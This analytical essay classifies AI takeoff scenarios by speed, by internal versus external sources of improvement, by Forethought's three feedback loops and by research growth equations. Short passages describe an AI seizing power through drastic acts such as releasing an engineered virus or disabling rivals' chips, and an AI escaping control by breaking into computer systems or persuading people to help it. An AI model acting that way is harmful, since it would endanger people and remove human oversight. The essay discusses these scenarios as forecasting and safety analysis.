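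**Does a mechanism explain the gap?** No mechanism separates fast takeoffs from slow ones by speed alone. Bostrom's boundaries follow the pace of human institutions, and Christiano chose his four-year and one-year periods for a forecast. A gap between continuous and discontinuous takeoffs could come from a single threshold that governs most of what AI can do in the world, or from a feedback loop that runs away once it becomes strong enough. If either exists, takeoffs with a sudden jump would differ in kind from those without one, however long they take. Yudkowsky's examples make such a threshold plausible, but nobody has yet located one in AI or shown that its effects would outweigh those of all the smaller thresholds.

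## External or internal takeoff

Takeoffs might fall into separate types according to their cause, though their length gives no reason to expect this. In 2024 a commenter on *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* suggested sorting takeoffs by where the progress happens. In an external takeoff, AI improves as part of the wider economy and research community. Chipmakers supply hardware, customers provide revenue, and rival laboratories borrow each other's ideas. In an internal takeoff, the improvement happens inside an AI system or a group of them. Outsiders can't follow the process, and almost nothing outside the AI affects it.

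The commenter thought that "continuous" and "discontinuous" misdescribe this difference, because an AI that redesigned itself would still do so in small steps. An AI that became 1 percent more capable every hour would be about five times as capable after a week and about 1,300 times as capable after thirty days. A regulator who inspected it once a month would see one enormous jump, even though someone reading its logs would see steady progress.

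The commenter who proposed these terms also doubted that they describe two real groups. The scenarios seemed to lie on a mostly smooth continuum, perhaps with no meaningful clusters, so the commenter meant the terms as names for the two ends of a range.

### Other names for a similar difference

One person replied that the new terms were a bit too "opinionated" about the mechanism. They weren't confident that self-improvement, or the lack of it, would be decisive, and didn't think the mechanism mattered much for strategy anyway.

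The first part of this objection is fair. A developer might reach superintelligence just by buying more computers, with no AI doing research and no boom in the wider economy. This takeoff depends on outside suppliers, but it is nothing like the broad economic process that "external" suggests. Another participant in the discussion described a world in which RSI takes over from human research but only continues the existing trend. That would be an internal takeoff without acceleration.

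A government can try to slow an external takeoff by restricting chip sales or licensing the companies that use AI. Neither measure does much against an internal takeoff, because the system already has everything it needs to improve itself.

A different commenter said that "soft takeoff" already had this meaning. In 2007, Stephan Bugaj and Ben Goertzel described three scenarios. In "capped intelligence", people keep every AI at or below a fixed level, roughly that of humans. In a soft takeoff, AI becomes far more powerful than humans, but slowly enough for people to stay involved. In a hard takeoff, its power increases extraordinarily fast, within months or less. The commenter's own 2012 work extended the limit for a hard takeoff to a few years, because society might need longer than that to react. As with Bostrom's classes, the boundary therefore depends on how quickly institutions can act.

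But soft takeoff isn't quite the same as external takeoff, because people can have time to intervene in a process that doesn't need them. For example, an AI that redesigned itself over twenty years using only its own data centre would give governments plenty of time to react, but its progress would be internal. Bugaj and Goertzel's categories combine the pace of progress with human involvement, whereas the newer terms only describe what the progress depends on.

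Another suggestion was to use the terms "isolated" and "integrated", which have the advantage of sounding like a matter of degree. A laboratory can have many or few links to the rest of the economy, and it can cut them one at a time.

The terms "economic" and "atomic", from the previous section, describe the order of events. The drastic act in an atomic takeoff could be, for example, releasing an engineered virus or disabling all the computer chips the AI doesn't control. The commenter who proposed these terms thought that Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect AI to reach the atomic stage eventually. They disagree about whether the economic stage comes first: Christiano says "probably" and Yudkowsky says "maybe". An AI can build up to an atomic takeoff using outside money and chips, so we can't infer from the term where the improvement came from.

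Coupling between human and AI progress is perhaps a more useful idea than any of these pairs. People might keep up with AI by learning from it and using it, and they can also study how AI systems work inside and share their findings with each other. If the coupling is weak, the important measure is how fast AI improves in calendar time. The commenter who raised this idea expected weak coupling, arguing that an advanced AI would think in ways very alien to us. The commenter guessed that Christiano expects stronger coupling because he thinks people can get a safe AI to do anything a dangerous one can.

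Coupling can be weak in an external takeoff. Thousands of firms might contribute to AI progress without any of their employees understanding the systems they help build.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on local growth

Another pair of terms, "concentrated" and "distributed", goes back to a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. They argued about whether a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world.

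Hanson expected AI to progress as most technologies do, through many teams that copy, buy and sell each other's advances. He asked readers to imagine that they were investors considering a business plan from UberTool, a company that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. UberTool plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what could convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools have always helped people make better tools, but bursts of such mutual improvement usually run out, and he counted no more than three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

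He pointed to a real case, the laboratory that the engineer Douglas Engelbart set up in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his own team build better tools. The team produced the mouse and some of the first hypertext, but it didn't take over the computer industry, and other people turned its ideas into products.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop had a fixed part, the engineer's brain. A better mouse makes an engineer's work easier but doesn't improve the brain. An AI that improves its own thinking would have no such fixed part, so each gain could help to produce the next. He also doubted that AI systems with different designs could easily share what they had learned. If they can't, more of the gains stay with the project that made them.

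Much of this disagreement depends on how fast the leading project improves and how long its rivals take to reach its current level. If the leader's ability doubles every *D* months and rivals trail by *L* months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*). With a three-month lag, that factor is 1.4 if ability doubles every six months, which looks like ordinary competition. It is 8 if ability doubles every month and about 8,000 if it doubles every week. Faster improvement can therefore turn Hanson's scenario into Yudkowsky's even if ideas leak at the same rate, and every lead in between is possible.

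The lag could also change. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic redacted what METR considered the most useful evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, supposedly because it might help competitors develop similar techniques. This partly supports both men. A company with valuable methods for speeding up its own research does try to keep them secret, as Yudkowsky's picture requires, but it would have little need to if competitors couldn't use them.

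Salvaggio also asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. If it means a model, then almost all of today's progress is external, because engineers, chip factories and investors contribute to every new version. If it means a company together with its models, much more of the progress is internal. If it means the whole economy, nothing is outside it, and the world was improving itself long before computers existed. Whether a takeoff counts as internal or external therefore depends on where the observer draws the boundary of the "self".

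### Where improvement comes from and where its effects appear

"External" is also ambiguous because it can mean either that the improvement depends on the outside world or that the outside world feels the effects along the way. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and drew on much of American industry to build the first atomic bombs, but the public saw no effect until August 1945. An AI project could similarly rely on thousands of suppliers while keeping its results secret.

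The opposite combination is an AI that does all its own research but changes the world slowly. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a Substack essay, argues that people who expect self-improvement to transform society very quickly are assuming that the whole economy improves itself, without physical or human constraints. Better models alone don't achieve this, and even with much better robots, a lot would remain "tethered to human time".

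The external/internal scheme has room for two positions, but at least three are common. On Christiano's older view, AI draws on the wider economy and visibly transforms it on the way to superintelligence. In the scenario Yudkowsky set out in his discussion with Christiano, AI gains its decisive abilities with little outside effect, and economic growth looks ordinary until disaster strikes. On the third view, the world will take decades to absorb AI, whether or not AI comes to improve itself.

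### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes the fullest case for the third view. Its writers, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, call AI "normal" because they see it as something people build and use, not a new species with a future of its own. A normal technology can still be a major one, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

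Their argument relies on a standard account of how innovations spread. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides Narayanan made for the World Bank, divides the process into invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces a method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Diffusion begins with early users, who might make simple apps for themselves, and continues as people and organisations adapt how they work. Narayanan stresses that the gap between models and products is big, and that we can't tell from a model's test scores whether a product based on it will be useful.

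*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates the core of the thesis, which is that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it, and that a long chain of causes connects the two. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society has many opportunities to shape the outcome and doesn't have to worry so much about how fast AI's abilities improve. They extend this to AI that improves itself, arguing that many limits on an AI's power are, and should be, outside it, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. Clinical trials, for example, would delay a vaccine even if an AI designed it in an hour.

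Their more recent work takes the same position. In 2026 Narayanan said in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that AI will change mental work as earlier technologies changed mechanical work, but over decades, because so many things have to go right before a business benefits much. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists a June 2026 essay arguing that AI won't replace software engineers, and an August 2026 essay arguing, from two case studies, that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. The August essay is about where improvement comes from, while their main thesis is about where and when its effects appear, so the thesis could survive even if agents learned to do open-ended research next year.

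Narayanan and Kapoor have some evidence that use lags behind ability. In remarks quoted by O'Reilly, Narayanan said that before the release of GPT-5 in 2025, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users and 7 percent of its paying users were using its reasoning models on a given day, although these were much better at hard problems. He said that recursive self-improvement, if it came, would follow the same pattern. In 2021, Kokotajlo forecast what AI would look like by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but say that his predictions about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he conceded. One forecaster's record can't establish much, but it illustrates that AI's abilities alone do little to determine how society uses them.

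If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the effects of AI should form a continuum even if its abilities don't. Suppose an AI that can do all of an accountant's work appears overnight, and a thousand firms adopt it at dates spread evenly over twenty years. The share of firms using it would rise by only 5 percentage points a year. In another essay, they state that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts, and staggered adoption is a good reason to expect that.

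But averaging only works when an effect depends on many adopters. If one firm is enough, the effect arrives when the quickest firm adopts the technology, however slow the rest are. This applies to weapons and to AI research, where a developer can use a new model in its own laboratory the day it finishes training, without waiting for customers to reorganise. An AI that escapes human control might not need anybody to adopt it. The limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on hold back people who follow laws, apply for permits and wait for trials, and it is less clear that they would hold back an AI that breaks into computer systems or persuades people to help it.

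Few of their critics deny the lag. Outlook India's *AI’s Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI's economic impact could be much greater than it is even if its abilities stopped improving, and blamed slow adoption on friction inside companies, uncertain regulation and institutional inertia. Narayanan could say nearly the same, but they disagree about whether something decisive can happen while most firms are still catching up.

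The LessWrong reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor don't believe they are understating AI's impact, but argues that they are. The journalist Derek Thompson calls their essay one of the wisest pieces of writing about AI, and notes that employment and wages are still rising for radiologists, whose jobs had recently seemed vulnerable. He also considers what happens if the essay is wrong, and describes the opposing view that AI able to write its own code will set off a cycle of self-improvement. Rising pay for radiologists isn't strong evidence against that view, because such a cycle could run for some time inside a few AI companies before it affected any hospital.

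Narayanan and Kapoor say their central claim is very weak and seems almost tautological to many readers. This makes it hard to refute but limits what follows from it. Even with a long causal chain between development and impact, the impact could be slow for nineteen years and catastrophic in the twentieth. To rule that out, they must also claim that the outside limits will hold against much more capable systems. They reject fast takeoff, but say that parts of their framework may need revising in a future too distant for anyone to usefully prepare for.

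### Early AGI and slow change

Many people who aren't very worried about AI have come to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can, within ten years. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra argues that they also expect AI to take a very long time to transform the real world. In effect, they believe in an extremely slow takeoff. Someone who knew only that they expect AGI by 2030 would misclassify their views.

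Cotra therefore prefers to measure takeoff by what happens in the outside world, especially in physical technology. Her baseline is the average pace of progress over the last twenty years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists in those fields, and asks how many years of progress at the baseline pace those fields would then make in each calendar year.

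On the fast view, AI that fully automates AI research becomes unfathomably superhuman within months. Physical technology hardly changes during those months, but afterwards the AI can produce inventions in months, weeks or days that would have taken humans centuries. On the slow view, the feedback loop is still powerful, but it starts only once AI and robots can also do the physical work of making chips, power plants and everything else that AI runs on. People would see the effects in factories before AI had fully automated science, but the world would still become unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that many sceptics think AI would speed up research only modestly, or would just keep it from slowing down.

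Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that people with this last view expect the world to change about as much between 2025 and 2050 as it did between 2000 and 2025. She thinks there is a pretty good chance that the world of 2050 will be as different from today's as today's is from that of hunter-gatherers, which she equates to 10,000 years of progress.

This measure makes the stakes easy to calculate. If physical technology advances by *m* old-style years per calendar year, a country with a six-month lead is *m*/2 old-style years ahead. When *m* is 1, the lead is six months, which is rarely decisive. At 10 it is five years, and at 1,000 it is five centuries, roughly the distance between a modern army and one with matchlock guns. Cotra's fast, slow and sceptical views are useful labels for ranges of *m*, but she presents the disagreement as one about a single parameter,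 and her account allows values between those ranges.

The choice of outside effect still matters. A commenter on *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term* suggested timing takeoff from the first AI incident that kills thousands of people to the first that kills hundreds of millions. Those events would be easy to observe, but the measure would miss a peaceful takeoff, and a government that waited for the second event would be too late to plan.

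Cotra's measure can differ sharply from one based on AI's mental abilities. On the fast view, those abilities rise quickly but smoothly from 2026 to 2029, while physical technology barely advances at first and then advances very rapidly. She thinks the trend in physical technology better reflects how takeoff will feel to people outside AI companies.

### Three imagined developers

We can also score the source of improvement by asking what share of next year's improvement an AI developer would lose if an outside supply stopped for the whole year. We can ask this of three imaginary developers. Alder is an ordinary company that buys chips, raises money from investors and learns from its customers. Birch's AI systems do most of its research and generate most of its training data, but it still rents its computers. Cedar owns its data centres and power supply, and its AI systems do all the research.

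| Outside supply cut off | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 70% | 30% | 5% |
| Capital | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Chips | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| Customers | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| Average | 75% | 50% | 10% |
| Largest single loss | 90% | 80% | 20% |

(The losses for one developer can add up to more than 100 percent, because the same improvement may need both chips and the capital to pay for them.)

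By average score, Birch is in the middle, somewhat closer to Alder than to Cedar. By largest single loss, Alder and Birch are close together and Cedar stands alone. Both measures are defensible, since the average reflects how much a developer relies on the outside world overall, and the largest loss reflects how badly one hostile supplier could hurt it. Cedar's position also depends on the period considered. Over ten years most of its chips would wear out, so unless it had learned to make its own, it would be nearly as dependent as the others.

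Better AI can move a developer away from Cedar's end. Suppose Birch takes twelve months to produce each new model, with nine months spent on work inside the company and three on waiting for chips and other supplies. If AI makes the inside work ten times faster, the nine months shrink to 0.9 and the total to 3.9. Waiting then rises from 25 percent of the total to 77 percent. Even if the inside work took no time, the three months of waiting would remain, so Birch could never produce models more than four times as fast.

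Birch has more reason to stop depending on suppliers as its research speeds up. Eliminating the wait for supplies would have cut the time per model from 12 months to 9 before the speed-up, and would cut it from 3.9 months to 0.9 afterwards. If AI can find a substitute for the outside supplies, for example by getting more out of the chips Birch already has, the company will probably move quickly towards the internal end. If it can't, Birch will still have to wait for supplies, however good its research becomes.

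This could push developers towards the two ends if all the outside supplies became replaceable at once, but they probably won't. AI systems can already produce some of their own training data, while replacing a chip factory would take robots, raw materials and years of construction. A developer that stops relying on outside supplies one by one passes through all the scores in between.

### Whether takeoffs gather at the ends

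The source of AI improvement is loosely related to the timing of its effects. If AI can't improve much without better chips and more power, then factories and power plants must grow first, and people will notice. If better software is enough, AI can improve a great deal before the economy changes. Internal takeoffs should therefore tend to have later and more sudden effects than external ones. There can be exceptions, because secrecy can hide the effects of an external process and slow adoption can delay the effects of an internal one.

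Intermediate cases look common. AI systems now write much of the code at the leading companies, but those companies still rely on human researchers, outside investors and other firms' chips, which puts them between Alder and Birch. The futurist Ramez Naam makes an intermediate forecast in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He expects AI to help improve itself and progress to be incredibly rapid by the standards of nearly any other technology, but he does not expect a sudden explosion. The future could also fall between the worldview of Narayanan and Kapoor and that of *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is hard to find a middle ground between the two, but their claim is about how the worldviews fit together, so it doesn't rule out an intermediate future.

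Birch moves from the middle of the range to one end when the measure is the largest loss instead of the average. Salvaggio's question causes a similar problem, because a human engineer's work at Alder is an external input if the "self" is the model and an internal one if it is the company.

The distinction between external and internal takeoff has a better candidate for a mechanism that would produce real clusters than speed did. A feedback loop can be strong enough to sustain progress with a fixed supply of outside inputs, or so weak that progress fades unless the supply keeps growing. Only the first kind can drive an internal takeoff for long. Naam estimates that the present loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he warns that he could be wrong and that better data are needed. The need for a minimum strength implies a real difference between takeoffs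 on either side of that threshold, but cases close to it would be hard to tell apart at first, as with chain reactions in uranium.

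## Classification by feedback loop

A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain progress with a fixed supply of chips might be strong enough if AI also designed the chips, or built them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, therefore sorts takeoffs by how much of its own supply chain AI has to improve.

### Three loops

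In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, training data and other techniques used to build the next AI. The central example is an AI company whose AI systems do all its research and engineering. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months, though improving a finished model takes much less time.

In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies that design chips (such as Nvidia), manufacture them (TSMC), and make the machines that print them (ASML). The same number of factories then produces better chips, and AI that runs on better chips does better chip research. Fitting new technology into factories and printing a useful stock of chips takes many months.

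In the chip production loop, robots mine the raw materials and build and run the factories that make more chips. The extra chips train better AI, which designs better robots. A new chip factory takes years to build.

These delays matter a lot because improvements compound. Suppose that each round of the software loop takes three months and makes AI research 50 percent more productive, while each round of the production loop takes two years. In two years, the software loop completes eight rounds and multiplies productivity by about 26. The production loop completes only one, which would have to produce a 26-fold gain to keep up. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of one round the "generation time" and argues that modellers have neglected it. It need not stay fixed, since better AI could shorten model training or factory construction.

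Forethought expects AI to take over the loops in the order given here. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies have plenty of data on how their own staff do it. Chip research is more varied, needs physical experiments, and depends on know-how that specialists teach their apprentices at companies that don't build AI. Chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed more slowly than most areas of AI. Forethought also expects the earlier loops to still be running when the later ones begin.

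This gives three kinds of intelligence explosion. In a software intelligence explosion, AI-driven software improvements are enough for rapid, accelerating progress. An AI-technology explosion also needs AI-driven improvements in chip technology, and a full-stack explosion needs all three loops.

### How strong the loops are, and how far they can go

Forethought estimates the chance that progress would accelerate once AI had fully automated the work in each loop: about 50 percent for a software explosion, 75 percent for an AI-technology explosion and 90 percent for a full-stack explosion. Progress accelerates if doubling the inputs to a loop more than doubles its output.

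For software, estimates based on past gains in the efficiency of AI algorithms fall on both sides of the threshold for acceleration. For chips, doubling all the inputs to hardware research has historically come with about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Forethought discounts this figure because AI would double only the thinking and chips are now closer to their physical limits, but it still gives the chip technology loop a 65 percent chance of accelerating on its own. It gives the production loop an 80 percent chance of doing so. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so output at least keeps pace with input, and any improvement in robot design would make output grow faster than input. Scarce raw materials could slow this growth, but in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

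Forethought's combined estimate of 75 percent is lower than it would be if the loops were independent. With a 50 percent chance for software and 65 percent for chip technology, the chance that at least one accelerates would then be 82.5 percent, and the combined chance could be higher still because two loops that were each too weak alone might succeed together. The lower estimate implies that the loops tend to be weak or strong together, which seems right, because a general shortage of good new ideas would affect both.

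All these figures leave out human bottlenecks such as regulation and war. That is a large omission for the full-stack explosion, which needs land, mines, power plants and permits. If there were a one in three chance of governments blocking it, its probability would fall from 90 percent to 60. A software explosion could happen inside existing data centres, so the same restrictions might lower its 50 percent only a little. The ranking of the three explosions by likelihood is therefore less secure than it appears from these figures.

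Forethought estimates how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for software efficiency) could grow. Software might add 12 or 13 orders of magnitude, depending on the version of the paper. Chip technology might add about 6 and chip production about 5, plus another 9 if solar panels in space captured all the sun's energy.

The software estimate starts from the human brain. If the first AI to match top human experts takes 10²⁹ arithmetic operations to train, and a person's learning takes the equivalent of about 10²⁴, then matching the brain's efficiency would yield 5 orders of magnitude. The other 7 orders of magnitude, which are very uncertain, come from improving on the brain. The estimate of 6 for chip technology is based on Landauer's limit, the physical minimum for the energy that ordinary computing uses, and only about 2 of those 6 seem reachable with the present kind of chip.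 The solar energy figure is much firmer than the software one, because we know how much energy the sun gives off but have no example of a learner more efficient than a brain.

Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so growing by 12 orders of magnitude would take roughly 12 years at that pace. Forethought thinks effective compute could conceivably double every day eventually, and then the same growth would take 40 days.

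### Seven combinations

The three feedback loops can run alone or together, in seven possible combinations. Forethought names only the three that fit the order in which it expects the loops to start.

| Loops running | Forethought's name | Room for growth (orders of magnitude) | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software explosion | 12 | 50% |
| Chip technology | None | 6 | 65% |
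| Chip production | None | 5 | 80% |
| Software and chip technology | AI-technology explosion | 18 | 75% |
| Software and chip production | None | 17 | 80–90% |
| Chip technology and chip production | None | 11 | 80–90% |
| All three | Full-stack explosion | 23 | 90% |

(The room for growth uses the lower figure for software and only energy captured on Earth. The two ranges in the last column follow from Forethought's other figures, if adding a loop never makes acceleration less likely.)

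Suppose robots can build and run chip factories starting in 2030, but AI research still depends on people until 2040. The production loop would then run alone for ten years. It would start slowly, with existing chip designs, and countries with a lot of heavy industry would probably lead it. In a review of the economic effects of full automation, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone, so that machines can replicate themselves, would dramatically raise growth, whereas automating research alone might not.

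But a different order would matter little unless the slower loops started many years before the software loop. If a factory takes two years to build, and AI takes over software research three years after robots take over construction, the production loop will have completed only one round before the much quicker software loop starts. If AI automated software and chip research on the same day, a software explosion would still come first because the software loop has shorter rounds.

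A more likely exception is an explosion driven by software and chip production but not chip technology. Robots might learn to build factories before AI can replace ASML's specialists, whose skills aren't written down. This explosion could grow by 17 orders of magnitude, almost as much as the 18 for an AI-technology explosion. Otherwise it would resemble a full-stack explosion, since it would need mines and construction sites and take years to get going. So two takeoffs of nearly the same size could differ in speed, location and who controls them, and one of them doesn't fit any of the three named types.

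### Why three loops?

An appendix to the paper calls the choice of three loops "natural but somewhat arbitrary" and lists ways to divide them further. Software could be split into the initial training of a model and later improvements to it, or into data generation and learning algorithms. Within chip technology, factories can often start printing a new Nvidia design immediately, whereas a new ASML machine has to be built and installed first, and basic materials research can take far longer to produce useful results. In chip production, assembling the final parts of a factory is quicker than building the machines that make its equipment.

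When the loops are divided this way, their delays overlap. Algorithms designed for new hardware have to wait for that hardware, so this part of the software loop can be slower than designing a chip for existing factories. Forethought replies that AI will take over the quickest parts first and use the resulting progress to shorten the rest, and that the slow parts often contribute little. This is a good reason to expect each loop to run faster than its slowest part. But on this account, developers also move gradually from quick improvements to slow ones, and there is no obvious point where one loop ends and the next begins.

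Other writers count the feedback loops differently. Ord gives six examples, four in software and two in chip technology. Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, list only two routes, software and hardware, and group the quality and quantity of chips under hardware. All these lists separate software from hardware, but not all of them separate better chips from more chips.

Davidson's later work with economists also makes the feedback loops harder to separate. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. It adds an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. The three loops of the 2025 classification leave out money, which could connect them all. For example, profits from better software can pay for chip factories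 long before a robot can build one.

### Who gains power

The scheme adds intermediate steps to the external/internal distinction. A software explosion is the most internal of the three, because it can run on chips a company already has. Forethought expects it to happen first in the United States, where most AI computing power is located, and thinks it could concentrate power in one country or even one company.

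An AI-technology explosion would also need the semiconductor industry, which would give Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands some indirect power over it. A full-stack explosion would spread power across mining, construction and energy as well, and would be more likely to involve countries such as China and Saudi Arabia, which can expand their industry quickly. Authoritarian governments might have an advantage here because they could keep savings and investment high.

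These tendencies could have exceptions. A company that bought mines, power plants and chip factories could keep a full-stack explosion largely in-house, and a government could take over a software explosion on the day it began.

The country that leads at the start of a takeoff may not keep its lead. In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to human-level AI but still come to dominate industry. They also suggest that having an economy twice the size of a rival's could amount to a 30-year lead in technology. On this view, the United States could win a software explosion and later lose its advantage, unless it used its better AI to build factories faster than anyone else.

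### The industrial explosion

The production loop affects much more than chips, since robots that can build a chip factory can probably build most other things. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes rapid growth in physical capabilities that would begin after the intelligence explosion and be slower at first. Millions of copies of a new AI can run as soon as its training ends, but manufacturing millions of robots would take years, even from a perfect design.

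Davidson and Hadshar divide this explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through their phones and advising them as they work. They estimate that more productive workers would double output, better-run organisations would triple it, and people moving from office jobs into manual work would double it again, for a combined gain of about tenfold. In the second stage, robots gradually take over physical work until a network of factories can reproduce itself without people. In the third, atomic-scale machines do the building.

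The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. With today's physical technology but abundant AI labour, Davidson and Hadshar tentatively expect a doubling to take about a year. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, they also expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

If the first doubling takes a year and each further doubling takes half as long as the last, the times are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, for a total of two years. If the growth rate doubles only once every five doublings, the total is ten years. Growth would hit some limit before the end of either series, but on these assumptions the industrial explosion would take somewhere between two and ten years, and nothing favours the ends of that range over the middle.

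Davidson and Hadshar base their estimate of the top speed on fruit flies, whose populations can double in days. Bacteria can double in hours, but they don't have brains. A reader of the LessWrong version of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that the fruit fly rate should be a lower bound on the top speed rather than an upper bound, since there is no reason to think evolution found the fastest possible design. The objection has some merit, but fruit flies can't build power stations, and machines that can might have to be slower. The policy researcher David Manheim has criticised the estimate for AI-directed workers because it assumes that productivity follows a bell curve. If a few workers are many times better than average, bringing everyone up to their level would raise output by much more than estimated, although AI advice may not be enough to teach others what makes those workers so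 good.

### Types or stages?

The traits of Forethought's three explosions are correlated. A takeoff that needs robots is likely to start more slowly, involve more countries and have more room to grow. Part of this is true by definition, because a full-stack explosion includes the other two loops and so must have more room to grow and more participants than either. The link between physical work and long delays is empirical, but, as with speed, it would also exist if takeoffs lay on a continuum.

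Intermediate cases seem common. When AI directs human builders, it speeds up chip production without robots, which falls between an AI-technology explosion and a full-stack one. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* adds that AI will automate the tasks in each loop gradually, so a loop may be half automated for years.

A single takeoff could also pass through all three explosions, which would make them stages of a takeoff rather than types. Forethought describes three scenarios it finds fairly plausible. In the gradual one, the software and chip technology feedback loops are too weak to cause explosions on their own, and a full-stack explosion starts slowly and eventually becomes extremely fast. In the bumpy one, a software explosion slows down after about 3 orders of magnitude of improvement, and the later explosions follow after a delay. In the rapid one,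 software improves by 6 orders of magnitude or more and shortens the delays in the chip loops so much that those loops take over before anyone notices a slowdown. Only the bumpy scenario has a visible gap between explosions.

The grouping depends partly on the scale used. If "many months" means nine months and "years" means just over two years, the delays of the three loops are about 3, 9 and 27 months. Chip production stands apart on an ordinary scale, but the three are evenly spaced on a logarithmic one. The line between software and hardware depends less on the scale, because it also marks a difference people would see, since only hardware progress needs new factories.

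As with external and internal takeoff, a minimum strength of feedback could separate the types. Forethought's chances imply a 50 percent probability that the software loop alone is strong enough for progress to accelerate, 25 percent that the chip technology loop is also needed, 15 percent that the production loop is needed too, and 10 percent that even all three together are too weak. These four cases don't overlap, but the contribution from outside software can be any size. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors makes growth run away within six years. That takeoff is a little more than a software explosion and far short of a full-stack one, and the share of work automated outside software could just as well be 2 percent or 40 percent.

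## Growth equations and their thresholds

The best argument that takeoff comes in real types starts from the mathematics of growth. In the equations economists use to model research, a small change in one parameter can turn a process that slows down into one that keeps speeding up. If AI research follows such an equation, every takeoff falls on one side or the other of a threshold set by the equation rather than by convention.

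### The research equation

Most recent models of self-improving AI begin with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing, and let *L* be the number of researchers. Then

rate of improvement in *A* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

Here δ is a constant for researcher productivity. The exponent λ measures duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice some of them try the same things, and at λ = 0.6 doubling their number makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas get to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If β = 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts the percentage growth a fixed team can achieve by about 29 percent.

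A fixed team of humans would therefore make slower and slower percentage gains. Automation changes this because better software also means more researchers. Ord, following Davidson and colleagues, sets *L* = *C* × *A*, where *C* is the computing power available for research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting this into the equation gives

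rate of improvement in *A* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

If *C* stays fixed, everything in front of the last term is a constant, *k*, and the equation reduces to *k* × *A*^*p*, with a growth exponent *p* = 1 + λ − β. (Ord calls this exponent *r*, but other writers use that letter for something else.) When *p* is 1, growth is exponential. When *p* is below 1, *A* keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls. When *p* is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises as *A* rises, and *A* reaches infinity in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity.

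Economists usually estimate the returns to research, *r*, instead of *p*. If *A* grows at a steady percentage rate, *L*^λ / *A*^β stays constant, so each doubling of *L* comes with λ/β doublings of *A*. The ratio λ/β is *r*. Both *r* and *p* cross 1 when λ equals β, but their distances from 1 can differ greatly because *p* − 1 = β(*r* − 1). For example, *r* is 1.2 both when λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 and when λ = 0.12 and β = 0.1, but *p* is 1.1 in the first case and only 1.02 in the second, which makes growth very nearly exponential. An estimate of *r* can therefore show which side of the threshold AI research is on without showing how fast growth will diverge from an exponential.

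The equation already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which people often raise as an objection to an intelligence explosion. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 again, each time *A* doubles, the larger AI workforce speeds up research by 52 percent and the harder ideas slow it by 29 percent, so growth becomes 7 percent faster. If λ is 0.4 instead, *r* is 0.8 and *p* is 0.9. Ideas get harder to find at the same rate as before, but the larger workforce adds only 32 percent, so growth becomes 7 percent slower with each doubling.

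### How long before the difference shows

A change of 7 percent per doubling is easy to miss at first. The table gives the time that three values of *p* need for various gains, if *k* is 1 and *A* starts at 1. (The formula is (*A*^(1 − *p*) − 1) / (1 − *p*), or the natural logarithm of *A* when *p* is 1.)

| Gain in capability | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 2.59 | 2.30 | 2.06 |
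| Thousandfold | 9.95 | 6.91 | 4.99 |
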